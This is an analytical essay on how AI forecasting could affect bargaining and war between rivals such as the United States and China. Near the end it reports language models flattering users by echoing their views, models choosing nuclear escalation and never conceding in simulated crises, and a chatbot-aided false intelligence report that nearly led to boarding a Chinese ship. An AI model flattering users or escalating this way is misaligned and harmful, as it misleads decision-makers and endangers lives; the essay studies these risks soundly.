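AI could help governments judge a rival's strength and intentions without relying on the rival's promises. If two rivals could both predict how a war between them would go, they would disagree less, and hidden strength and mutual optimism would cause fewer wars. This would work only if AI made better estimates than human analysts do, both governments had such estimates, the estimates roughly agreed, and leaders believed them.

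Sarah Kreps's proposal for shared simulations is the most promising version of this argument. In the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, she treats AGI as "cognitive infrastructure" that could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings. If rivals used the same simulation, each would see the same result and know that the other had seen it.

In the earlier air-strike example, A was 90 percent sure that its AI system would work in combat, and B thought the chance was 20 percent. A deal was impossible because the difference between their estimates, multiplied by the 0.4 that a working system added to A's chance of winning, exceeded the 0.25 that would be lost in a war. Suppose they test the system in a shared simulation and agree on how often the simulation gives the right answer.

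| Simulation's accuracy and result | A's belief that the system works | B's belief | Difference × 0.4 | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No simulation | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.280 | No |
| 80%, system works | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.189 | Yes |
| 80%, system fails | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.253 | No |
| 90%, system works | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.118 | Yes |
| 90%, system fails | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.189 | Yes |

A simulation that is right 90 percent of the time makes a deal possible whatever its result. If it is right only 80 percent of the time, the two sides can still fall just short of a deal because A was so confident at the start.

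The simulation can keep the peace even if it is wrong. If both governments believe that A would win with probability 0.7 when the true figure is 0.5, they can divide the prize on that basis, at least until one discovers the mistake.

Getting honest information into the simulation is harder. In the game about a hidden breakthrough, a weak B could gain up to 0.3 by passing as strong, so it would be tempted to enter a breakthrough it hadn't made. A strong B might leave out a real breakthrough that A could counter. The governments could enter their secrets into a sealed computer that revealed only the odds, but A knows what it entered, so if it could run the simulation many times, it could work out B's secrets from the odds. Rivals would probably find it easier to simulate how a naval accident might escalate than who would win a war, because they would have to reveal much less.

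### How well AI forecasts

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score. They take the difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), square it, and average the results over all the questions. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25, and someone who gives 70 percent to a series of events that all happen scores 0.09.

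ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks about events that haven't happened yet, so models can't have learned the answers in training. The questions cover subjects including economics, politics and armed conflict. Some resolve within a week, while others take much longer. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.101 for the best model it had tested, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. Lower scores are better. From the trend in scores, the institute projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Models released in 2026 are much stronger than GPT-4.5, so the best may well have caught up.

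Other systems predict only violence. VIEWS, which researchers in Uppsala and Oslo run, forecasts deaths from armed conflict for each month up to three years ahead. Such systems do best where people are already fighting, because recent deaths are a good guide to next month's. They do much worse at predicting new conflicts in peaceful places, and a war between the United States and China would be such a conflict.

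Armed forces have tried similar tools. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) mentions tests by the consultancy Rhombus Power and by contractors who worked with American special forces. By late 2020, an American tool called Raven Sentry predicted insurgent attacks in Afghanistan with about 70 percent accuracy. It was about as accurate as human analysts and much faster. Its developers could measure its accuracy because the Taliban attacked so often.

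### Predicting a war that has never happened

In the bargaining model, rivals need to agree on who would win a war in order to avoid one, but nobody can check that forecast unless the war happens.

Fearon makes this objection to simulating a disarming nuclear strike. It also applies to forecasting a whole war between great powers, which further requires predicting how allies, factories and voters would respond.

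Even forecasts of whether such a war will break out are almost impossible to grade. Suppose one model puts the chance of war at 2 percent a year and another at 0.5 percent. Fifty years of peace would have a 36 percent chance of happening if the first model were right and a 78 percent chance if the second were, so those fifty years would favour the second model by only about two to one.

It is hard to test an AI's war forecasts against past wars. A model trained on accounts of the First World War, for example, could recall the outcome instead of predicting it. Researchers could train a model only on texts written before the war in question, but there have been few wars between great powers, and none between two states with large nuclear arsenals and advanced AI. An AI that accurately predicted the results of missile tests, military exercises and smaller wars would deserve more trust, although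 it could still be wrong about how everything would interact in a much larger war.

Deliberate randomness also limits prediction. In the earlier game about secret AI programmes, B built one about 22 percent of the time. Even an AI with a perfect model of B's strategy could predict only that probability until B made its choice. A missile that changes course at random is unpredictable in the same way.

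Chance makes the outcome of a war uncertain, but two governments can still agree on the odds. If both put them at 50–50, for example, they can make a deal. The lack of data for testing forecasts is a bigger obstacle than chance, because it lets a government reasonably reject a forecast it doesn't like.

### When only one side's estimates improve

Both the United States and China are seeking AI for military intelligence. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that China's armed forces published in 2023 and 2024, including requests for AI to help with surveillance and targeting. These requests indicate what the armed forces want, but not necessarily what they already have.

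Some tools don't require secret information. The Chinese firm Jing'an said it had used ship and flight data to track more than 100 American warships in early 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). American officials doubted that such firms could penetrate the US military's stealth communications. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes Anthropic's account of an Iran-linked user who used its Claude models to help build a system for tracking the US Navy from public information. Governments are therefore likely to have some AI-aided estimates, but not equally good ones at the same time.

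Better forecasting on only one side can cause a war that the two sides would have avoided if both had remained ignorant. Suppose A would really win with probability 0.8, but both governments think the odds are even. If war would cost A 0.10 of the prize and B 0.15, they can easily agree on an equal split. If A's AI finds the true figure, A will accept no less than 0.70 of the prize. B still thinks its own chance is 0.5 and wants at least 0.35. Their demands add up to 1.05, which is more than the whole prize, so no deal is possible. A could show B the forecast, but B knows that A would show it a forecast favoring A whatever the true odds were.

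Here the AI gave A information that B didn't have, which created private information where there had been none. In the game about a hidden breakthrough, by contrast, A could prevent a war by learning something that B already knew.

### False data and hidden resolve

A rival will try to disrupt its enemy's AI. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that China's army trains its troops in "counter-AI warfare". They learn to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to put junk or poisoned data into an opponent's systems. They also practise spotting errors in their own systems.

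Deception can make an accurate AI system nearly useless for bargaining. In the hidden-breakthrough game, A makes the safe demand only if it thinks B is at least 60 percent likely to be strong. Suppose A initially puts that chance at 50 percent, and its AI correctly identifies both strong and weak opponents 90 percent of the time. A report that B is strong raises A's estimate to 90 percent.

Now suppose a weak B can fake the signs of strength in half the cases that the AI would otherwise have judged correctly. The same report then raises A's estimate that B is strong to only 62 percent, barely enough for A to make the safe demand. If the weak B succeeds in 60 percent of those cases, the estimate is 58 percent, and A makes the larger, riskier demand. A strong B then has to fight even though the AI identified it correctly, because A knows how often weak states fool the system.

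Governments also mislead themselves. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) warns that Chinese subordinates filter intelligence to match what their leaders expect, which may give those leaders a false sense of military readiness. An AI trained on those reports could reproduce the same optimism in estimates that look more precise. Other governments have this problem too, but it is harder to correct where officials can't safely deliver bad news.

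Resolve may be even harder to estimate, because sometimes it doesn't form until a crisis begins. In January 1950 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described a defence perimeter in Asia that left out South Korea. American military planners also saw little strategic value in the country. An AI that had read all their secret papers that spring might reasonably have predicted that the United States wouldn't fight for South Korea. But after North Korea invaded in June, President Truman decided within days to fight.

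AI could still help when leaders are hiding a decision they have already made. But a leader who knew that a rival was using AI to study every speech and troop movement for signs of resolve would take care to give the impression they wanted.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An AI chatbot had helped to produce the report. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode that September in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

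Schuler recounts CNN's report, which cites four people familiar with the episode. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The system reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote up the finding in the usual format for military intelligence, so the mistake looked official when it reached other officers.

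American forces prepared to intercept the ship. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board it, and the other two said military aircraft were already in the air. The military called off the operation after someone rechecked the underlying intelligence. Schuler and AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), published in The Straits Times, credit officials with finding the error, while The Jerusalem Post credits an analyst. CNN couldn't determine what the ship was really carrying.

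On the day the story appeared, the Pentagon said it was committed to "rigorous verification" of intelligence, according to Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia tras artículo de un plan* (2026). Schuler also cites CNN's finding that different parts of the military use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for checking what the systems produce.

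One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, argues that the episode could have led to human extinction. Both judgements depend on how China would have responded to a boarding, which nobody knows. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship spent weeks at sea before an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. Human analysts made that mistake, and it caused a diplomatic quarrel but no war. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous, particularly now that China is much stronger.

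The 1993 case also means that the 2026 error doesn't prove AI less accurate than people. But AI lets analysts check far more cargoes, and when real threats are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose a system correctly clears 99.9 percent of harmless cargoes. If it checks 10,000 cargoes and one contains nuclear parts, it will raise about ten false alarms and at most one correct one, so a military that acted on every alarm would usually be wrong.

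The Chinese government couldn't easily have corrected the mistake. If the Americans had asked what was on board, it would have denied that the ship was carrying nuclear parts, whether or not the accusation was true. If the crew had resisted, the Americans might have taken that as confirmation, while China would have seen an unprovoked attack on a merchant ship.

Erskine and Miller worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer produces. They think people are especially likely to defer to language models because the models seem to reason and weigh evidence as a person would. The readers of the false report may simply not have realized that AI had written it, because its format gave them little reason to suspect so. Labelling AI-written intelligence and linking each claim to its original source would make errors easier to catch, although checking takes time that commanders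 may think they don't have.

Leaders may also trust AI too little, and dismiss an unwelcome forecast as easily as they dismiss an opponent's firmness in a crisis. The optimistic argument holds only if leaders believe accurate forecasts of their own defeat and doubt false reports that look convincing.

### When a better forecast starts a war

A forecast can make war more likely even if it is perfect and leaders believe it. In the running preventive-war example, A has a 0.6 chance of winning now, and attacking is worth 2.9 to it. Suppose A doesn't know whether B's AI programme will succeed. If the programme succeeds, A's chance of winning will drop to 0.2 and waiting will be worth at most 1.9. If it fails, A's chance will stay at 0.6 and waiting could be worth as much as 3.5.

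If A puts the probability of success at q, the most it can expect from waiting is

(1 − q) × 3.5 + q × 1.9 = 3.5 − 1.6q.

A attacks when this is less than 2.9, which happens when q is more than 0.375. If A has an AI that can predict without error whether the programme will succeed, A will attack when it predicts success and wait when it predicts failure.

| A's estimate that B will succeed | Most A can expect by waiting | Chance of war without the AI | Chance of war with the AI |
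|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.34 | 0 | 10% |
| 20% | 3.18 | 0 | 20% |
| 40% | 2.86 | 100% | 40% |
| 60% | 2.54 | 100% | 60% |

The last column assumes that A's original estimate was accurate. In the first two rows, A's worry was too vague to justify an attack, but in some cases the AI gives A a definite reason to attack. In the last two rows, A would have attacked on suspicion alone, and the AI prevents some of these wars by showing that the danger isn't real.

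Better forecasting is therefore most likely to cause a preventive war when governments are only mildly worried about a rival's AI. Burdette and Demelash think a preventive war over AGI is unlikely, and governments that share that view are closer to the top of the table. Between nuclear powers, the result would more likely be sabotage than open war.

A shared simulation doesn't solve this problem. Even if both governments agreed that A's chance of winning was about to drop to 0.2, A would still attack because B couldn't promise to hold back later.

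An early forecast is less dangerous than a late one, because it gives A and B time to bargain over the programme itself. But to bargain, B would have to know what A had learned. A might hesitate to tell B, because B could then work out which spies or broken codes had supplied the data and cut them off.

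## Psychological and domestic-politics challenges to the theory

Even a perfect forecast may not keep the peace if a leader misreads it or wants a war that would hurt the country. The model used so far rules out both problems by assuming that a state acts as one person, weighs the costs of war correctly and updates its beliefs correctly on new information. Baliga and Sjöström list unitary actors and the absence of misperceptions among the simplifications in their survey. Fearon thought that wars in which leaders benefit and the population suffers were "very important empirically", but he left them out of his 1995 article.

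### Overconfidence

The political scientist Dominic Johnson and his colleagues asked 200 volunteers to predict how well they would do in a computer war game, then had them play it as the leader of a fictional country. According to a New Scientist report that Daily Kos reposted, overconfident players were more likely to start wars and did worse in the fighting. Because the study only measured players' confidence, another trait, such as aggressiveness, might explain both the confidence and the attacks.

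Officials are overconfident too. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports a survey of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They estimated the chances that various statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When they put the chance at 90 percent, the statement was true only 57 percent of the time. Ninety-six percent of them would have scored better if they had been less certain in every answer. Two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. These were quick intuitive judgements, and no Chinese officials took part.

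In the model, overconfidence raises a government's estimate of its own chance of winning. In the first example, the true chances were 0.60 and 0.40, and war would destroy 0.25 of the prize. If each side overestimates its chance by 0.13, the estimates add up to 1.26 and no deal is possible. Overconfidence also makes the losses from war look smaller, as *Fortune Favours the Bold* notes. If each side expects only half its true losses, overestimating their chances of winning by 0.07 each is enough to prevent a deal.

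Overconfidence therefore worsens mutual optimism instead of adding a new cause of war. It also makes the optimism harder to correct, because a rational government becomes less confident when its rival turns out to be willing to fight, but an overconfident one may conclude that the rival is deluded.

*Fortune Favours the Bold* finds in a computer simulation that competition between states favoured the overconfident ones. They came to dominate because they attempted conquest more often, while unbiased states passed up fights they would probably have won. Overconfidence is unlikely to bring the same advantage between nuclear powers, since one mistaken attack could destroy the attacker.

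### Loss aversion

People usually dislike losing something more than they enjoy gaining it. In an experiment published in 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler randomly divided 77 students into groups and gave one group coffee mugs. The median student with a mug wanted at least $7.12 to sell it, while the median student in another group would pay at most $2.87 for one.

Loss aversion alone can favour peace. Suppose A holds 0.70 of the prize and B holds 0.30, each has an even chance of winning a war, and war costs each 0.10. B expects 0.40 from fighting, so without loss aversion it would threaten to attack unless it got more. Compared with what B has now, war offers even chances of gaining 0.60 and losing 0.40. If B weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, the possible loss counts as 0.80, which outweighs the possible gain, so B prefers to leave things as they are.

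But people also take risks to avoid a certain loss. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Kahneman asked students how to respond to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group could save 200 people for certain or take a one-third chance of saving everyone, and 72 percent chose the certain option. Another group faced the same choice, worded in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain or there was a one-third chance that nobody would, and 78 percent chose the gamble.

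This is dangerous when each government feels that the whole prize is already its own, because any compromise then feels like a loss to both. Suppose that in the first example each side feels a loss of size L as the square root of L, so that further losses hurt less and less. For A, war means a 60 percent chance of losing only the 0.10 it spends on fighting and a 40 percent chance of losing 1.10. That feels as bad as a certain loss of 0.37, so A will accept no less than 0.63 of the prize, up from 0.50. B's minimum rises from 0.25 to 0.36. The width of the bargaining range shrinks from 0.25 to less than 0.01.

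Fearon doubted that many rulers had a strong taste for risk. These experiments suggest that ordinary people develop one when they face losses. American leaders might regard their country's lead in AI as already theirs, while Chinese leaders might feel entitled to catch up. Both could then see the same agreed limit as a loss.

### Reading hostile intent into ambiguous acts

In a 1980 experiment by the psychologist Kenneth Dodge, 90 schoolboys each learned that another boy had spoiled their work on a puzzle. When the other boy had clearly meant to do it, all of them tended to retaliate. When his intention was unclear, boys with a record of aggression reacted as if he had done it on purpose, and the others reacted as if it had been an accident.

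Governments are very different from schoolboys, but they face the same ambiguity. Lake and Wan note that arming for defence reveals little about a state's intentions, so its rival may arm in response and set off a spiral.

In the earlier model of assurances, a lagging state waited if it put the chance that the leader would subjugate it at 10 percent or less. Suppose its estimate is 8 percent, and the leader then moves its AI chips into a bunker, which peaceful and aggressive leaders are equally likely to do. The estimate should stay at 8 percent, but if the lagging state wrongly thinks an aggressive leader is twice as likely to make this move, its estimate rises to 15 percent and it attacks. Hostile attribution makes the commitment problem worse because the leader's promises become harder to believe. It can also make a government too quick to suspect a secret programme.

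### From individuals to governments

These experiments tested individuals, but the theory is about states. Powell (2017), in *Research Bets and Behavioral IR*, calls this a fundamental challenge for psychological research on international relations. Scholars can assume that a ministry or a state has the same biases as a person, but evidence about individuals only weakly supports that assumption. *Rationality in International Relations* adds that psychological critics haven't specified when distorted decisions are most likely.

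Groups don't necessarily correct their members' mistakes, however. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* cites research by Joshua Kertzer and colleagues showing that individual biases persist in groups, and notes that discussion can make these biases worse if it silences dissent. Leaders in a fast crisis may also have little time for discussion.

### Leaders who gain more than their countries

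A leader can judge a war perfectly and still want it for selfish reasons. In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli define political bias as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what the country has at risk. An unbiased leader has a ratio of 1. A ruler who keeps much of the plunder, or who wins glory that citizens don't share, has a higher ratio. A democratic leader who would lose office after a defeat may have a ratio below 1.

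Write B for this ratio, p for the country's chance of winning, G for the fraction of the loser's wealth that the winner takes, and C for the fraction of its own wealth that each country loses by fighting. If the two countries are equally rich, a leader wants war when

B × p × G > C + (1 − p) × G.

Suppose each country has wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning, the winner takes 40 from the loser, and fighting costs each side 10. Each country's expected gain is then 20 and its expected loss, including the cost of fighting, is 30, so the condition becomes B > 1.5. War costs each country 10 on average, so an unbiased leader would pay up to 10 to avoid it.

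The other country's leader has 10 percent of its wealth at risk and so expects to lose 3 by fighting. The table shows how the result depends on this leader's share of any gains, including payments from the rival.

| Leader's share of gains | Bias | Leader's expected profit from war | Smallest payment the leader accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | −1 | None needed | Peace |
| 20% | 2 | +1 | 5 | Peace, for a payment of 5 to 10 |
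| 30% | 3 | +3 | 10 | Both sides indifferent |
| 40% | 4 | +5 | 12.5 | War |

In the last row, the leader keeps only 40 percent of any payment, so a payment must reach 12.5 to match an expected profit of 5. The result would be the same if the leader took only 10 percent of the gains but bore 2.5 percent of the losses. War follows even though both sides know the odds, can divide the money however they like and can enforce the deal. Political bias is therefore a new cause of war, one that Fearon's assumption of unitary states rules out.

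In this example, the rival could keep the peace by paying 5 to the leader personally. A leader who wants glory, or who needs a victory to stay in power, is much harder to buy off.

A country may even benefit from a biased leader. An unbiased leader in the example wouldn't threaten war and would get nothing. A leader who keeps 20 percent of the gains can extract a payment of 5 to 10, and the rest of the country gets four fifths of it. Jackson and Morelli find that when such payments are possible, at least one of the two countries will choose a biased leader. War can follow if a country makes this choice before it knows how strong its rival will be.

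Jackson and Morelli suggest that checks and balances reduce bias in democracies, which might explain why democracies rarely fight each other. AI could weaken these checks. A ruler who relied on AI systems instead of soldiers and officials would need to keep fewer people satisfied, so might suffer less from a war that went badly.

### Audience costs

A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down may lose support at home, which political scientists call an **audience cost**. In a 2007 survey experiment by Michael Tomz, disapproval of an American president was about 16 percentage points higher when he threatened to defend a country and then didn't than when he stayed out from the start.

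Audience costs turn a public threat into a costly signal of resolve, which can ease the problem of private information.

But audience costs also narrow the bargaining range. In the first example, A would accept 0.50 of the prize and B would accept 0.25. Suppose each leader has publicly demanded more than any compromise could give, and would lose 0.15 by accepting less but nothing by going to war. A now needs 0.65 and B needs 0.40, which adds up to 1.05, more than the whole prize. In general, no deal is possible if the two audience costs add up to more than the combined cost of war.

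Baliga and Sjöström describe a similar trap from the 1750s, when Britain and France sent expeditions and built forts in the Ohio River Valley to strengthen their claims to it. Their forces clashed, and neither government could back down from a war that neither had wanted.

The Chinese government has audiences too, though it can partly control them. It allowed protests after American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, but prevented them after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001. Leaders can also avoid audience costs by making concessions in secret, as President Kennedy did in 1962 when he privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. A concession on AI could be harder to keep secret if private companies had to be told about it.

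### Who influences leaders in Washington and Beijing?

American AI companies have moved closer to the armed forces. Erskine and Miller report that in late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each agreed to supply their models for national security work through defence-industry partners. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, and that June the US Army commissioned four Silicon Valley executives as lieutenant colonels.

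These companies gain from military contracts and from a government that wants to win an AI race, but they wouldn't necessarily gain from war, which could destroy their data centres and cut off their supply of Taiwanese chips. Their influence is more likely to raise leaders' estimates of what AI can do, and so of how much their country would lose by falling behind.

Armed forces have a similar incentive to exaggerate. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. An adviser who wants a larger budget may report a threat whether or not it is real, and a leader who knows this learns little from the report.

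Official policy now makes it harder for either the American or the Chinese government to be seen slowing down on AI. AI Frontiers quotes an American national security strategy that says AI "will decide the future" and a Chinese five-year plan that promises "extraordinary measures" to lead in it.

Voters may restrain American leaders in other ways. AI Frontiers reports that only 3 percent of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all the time, and argues that a president who proposed giving AI control of nuclear weapons would soon be out of office. In China, only Xi Jinping, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, can authorize a nuclear launch. He has little reason to give that authority to a machine, but fewer people can correct him if he misjudges a crisis.

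### Was Iraq a bargaining failure?

In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, David Lake (2010) tests the theory against the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He agrees that there was a commitment problem, since Saddam Hussein couldn't credibly promise not to build banned weapons, but argues that the theory can't explain why neither side found a way around it. The Bush administration already believed that Saddam was uniquely evil, and both governments deluded themselves. Saddam also wanted Iran and potential rebels at home to think he might have banned weapons, even though this alarmed the United States. Lake adds that the theory ignores domestic interest groups and the cost of governing a country after defeating it, and he calls for a new behavioural theory of war.

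Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, reply that rational leaders could have made the same choices. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had made the American government less willing to accept even a small risk that Iraq was secretly building nuclear weapons. It attacked Iraq rather than North Korea, which did have a nuclear weapons programme, because North Korea could do much more damage in a war. Saddam's decision to risk an invasion wasn't irrational, since he hoped that Russia or France would prevent one, or that casualties would turn Americans against it. Debs and Monteiro accept that there were misperceptions, but argue that the war could have happened without them.

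Lake answered that almost everyone in the administration was certain Iraq had a programme, so uncertainty wasn't the problem. He also pointed out that a rational model can predict a war without being the right explanation of it. Debs and Monteiro thought instead that American officials weren't sure Iraq was arming but couldn't rule it out.

Lake's point about the occupation seems the strongest, and the model can show how much it might have mattered. In the earlier example of a secret programme, A attacked if it put the chance that B had one above one in eight. That threshold was the combined cost of war, 0.20 (0.10 for each side), divided by the 1.6 that A stood to lose from a secret programme. If A had overlooked an occupation that raised its own cost to 0.50, while B's stayed at 0.10, the true threshold would have been 0.60 / 1.6, or three in eight.

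The main rationalist defence of the theory is that it provides a baseline, and comparing a real decision with that baseline can show where a government went wrong. Fearon argued in 1995 that nobody could test rationalist explanations against other kinds until it was clear what a rationalist explanation was. Lake and Wan now call doubts about leaders' rationality the theory's major challenge, but they also say that many scholars explain seemingly irrational wars by the incentives of leaders, advisers and voters.

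The defence works only if researchers have independent evidence of a mistake. If they can assume whatever costs and beliefs make a war look rational, they can't use the baseline to identify mistakes. A better test is to compare a government's earlier estimates with what happened, as the survey of officials did on a small scale.

### Believing too little or too much about superintelligence

Mueller argued that leaders' expectations about AI may matter more for peace than its real progress, and leaders could overestimate or underestimate that progress. In the survey of officials, statements they gave a 10 percent chance of being true were true 32 percent of the time. If leaders judge AI this badly, they may be as likely to dismiss a real danger as to believe in one that doesn't exist.

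Leaders have good reason to discount claims about superintelligence from companies trying to raise money, but that habit would be hard to drop if one of the claims turned out to be true. Leaders who accept the claims may overreact to small changes. AI Frontiers notes that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a better model than Americans expected, commentators immediately called it a "Sputnik moment".

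AI advisers could make leaders' mistakes worse. Training that rewards answers people like can teach a language model to agree with its user, and automation bias would then make leaders more likely to trust its answers.

In the earlier air-strike example, A and B disagreed about whether A's AI system would work in combat. Suppose their disagreement is now mild, with A putting the chance at 60 percent and B at 40. Each government asks its own AI adviser, which it believes is right 80 percent of the time. Each adviser only repeats what its user already thinks, so the answers contain no new information, but A's estimate still rises to 86 percent and B's falls to 14. The difference between their estimates, multiplied by the 0.4 that a working system adds to A's chance of winning, rises from 0.08 to about 0.29. A deal was easy before, but it is now impossible because 0.29 exceeds the 0.25 that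 war would destroy.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested whether language models escalate conflicts when they make the decisions themselves. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

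| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% (one deliberate choice) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% (both by simulated accident) |

No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and attacks led the opponent to de-escalate only 25 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all of its games with a deadline, but in only 17 percent of its games without one.

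In games about rising and declining powers, the models always gave preventive reasons for acting before the balance shifted. But this is weak evidence that they worked out the logic of preventive war themselves, because the scenario included a statement that the opportunity might not come again. Payne also notes that the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change in behaviour.

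Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used single questions instead of long games. They gave eight models many versions of 151 scenarios, repeated each version five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises that could escalate, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time but to threaten their use 8 to 22 percent of the time.

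The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look. Payne counts games in which a model used nuclear weapons at least once, and an average game lasted about 16 turns. A model with a 10 percent chance of using them on each turn would do so in about 81 percent of such games. Payne's models also played to win against an opponent that fought back.

The models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who wanted support for a threat could keep asking until a model gave it. The wording of the prompt also matters. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland with models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a prompt that emphasised coercion raised the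 rate of escalation from 10.7 to 28.6 percent.

These results do not show how often a government would escalate. The models had no voters, generals or families to answer to, and real leaders could reject their advice. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models'. An earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison, and Payne reports that the models in that study were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

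The answer options that researchers offer can also make models look less willing to bargain than they are. Jensen and colleagues originally asked models arms control questions that offered only a choice between cooperating and refusing. When they let models reject the listed answers on a sample of these questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 cases and proposed conditional cooperation each time.
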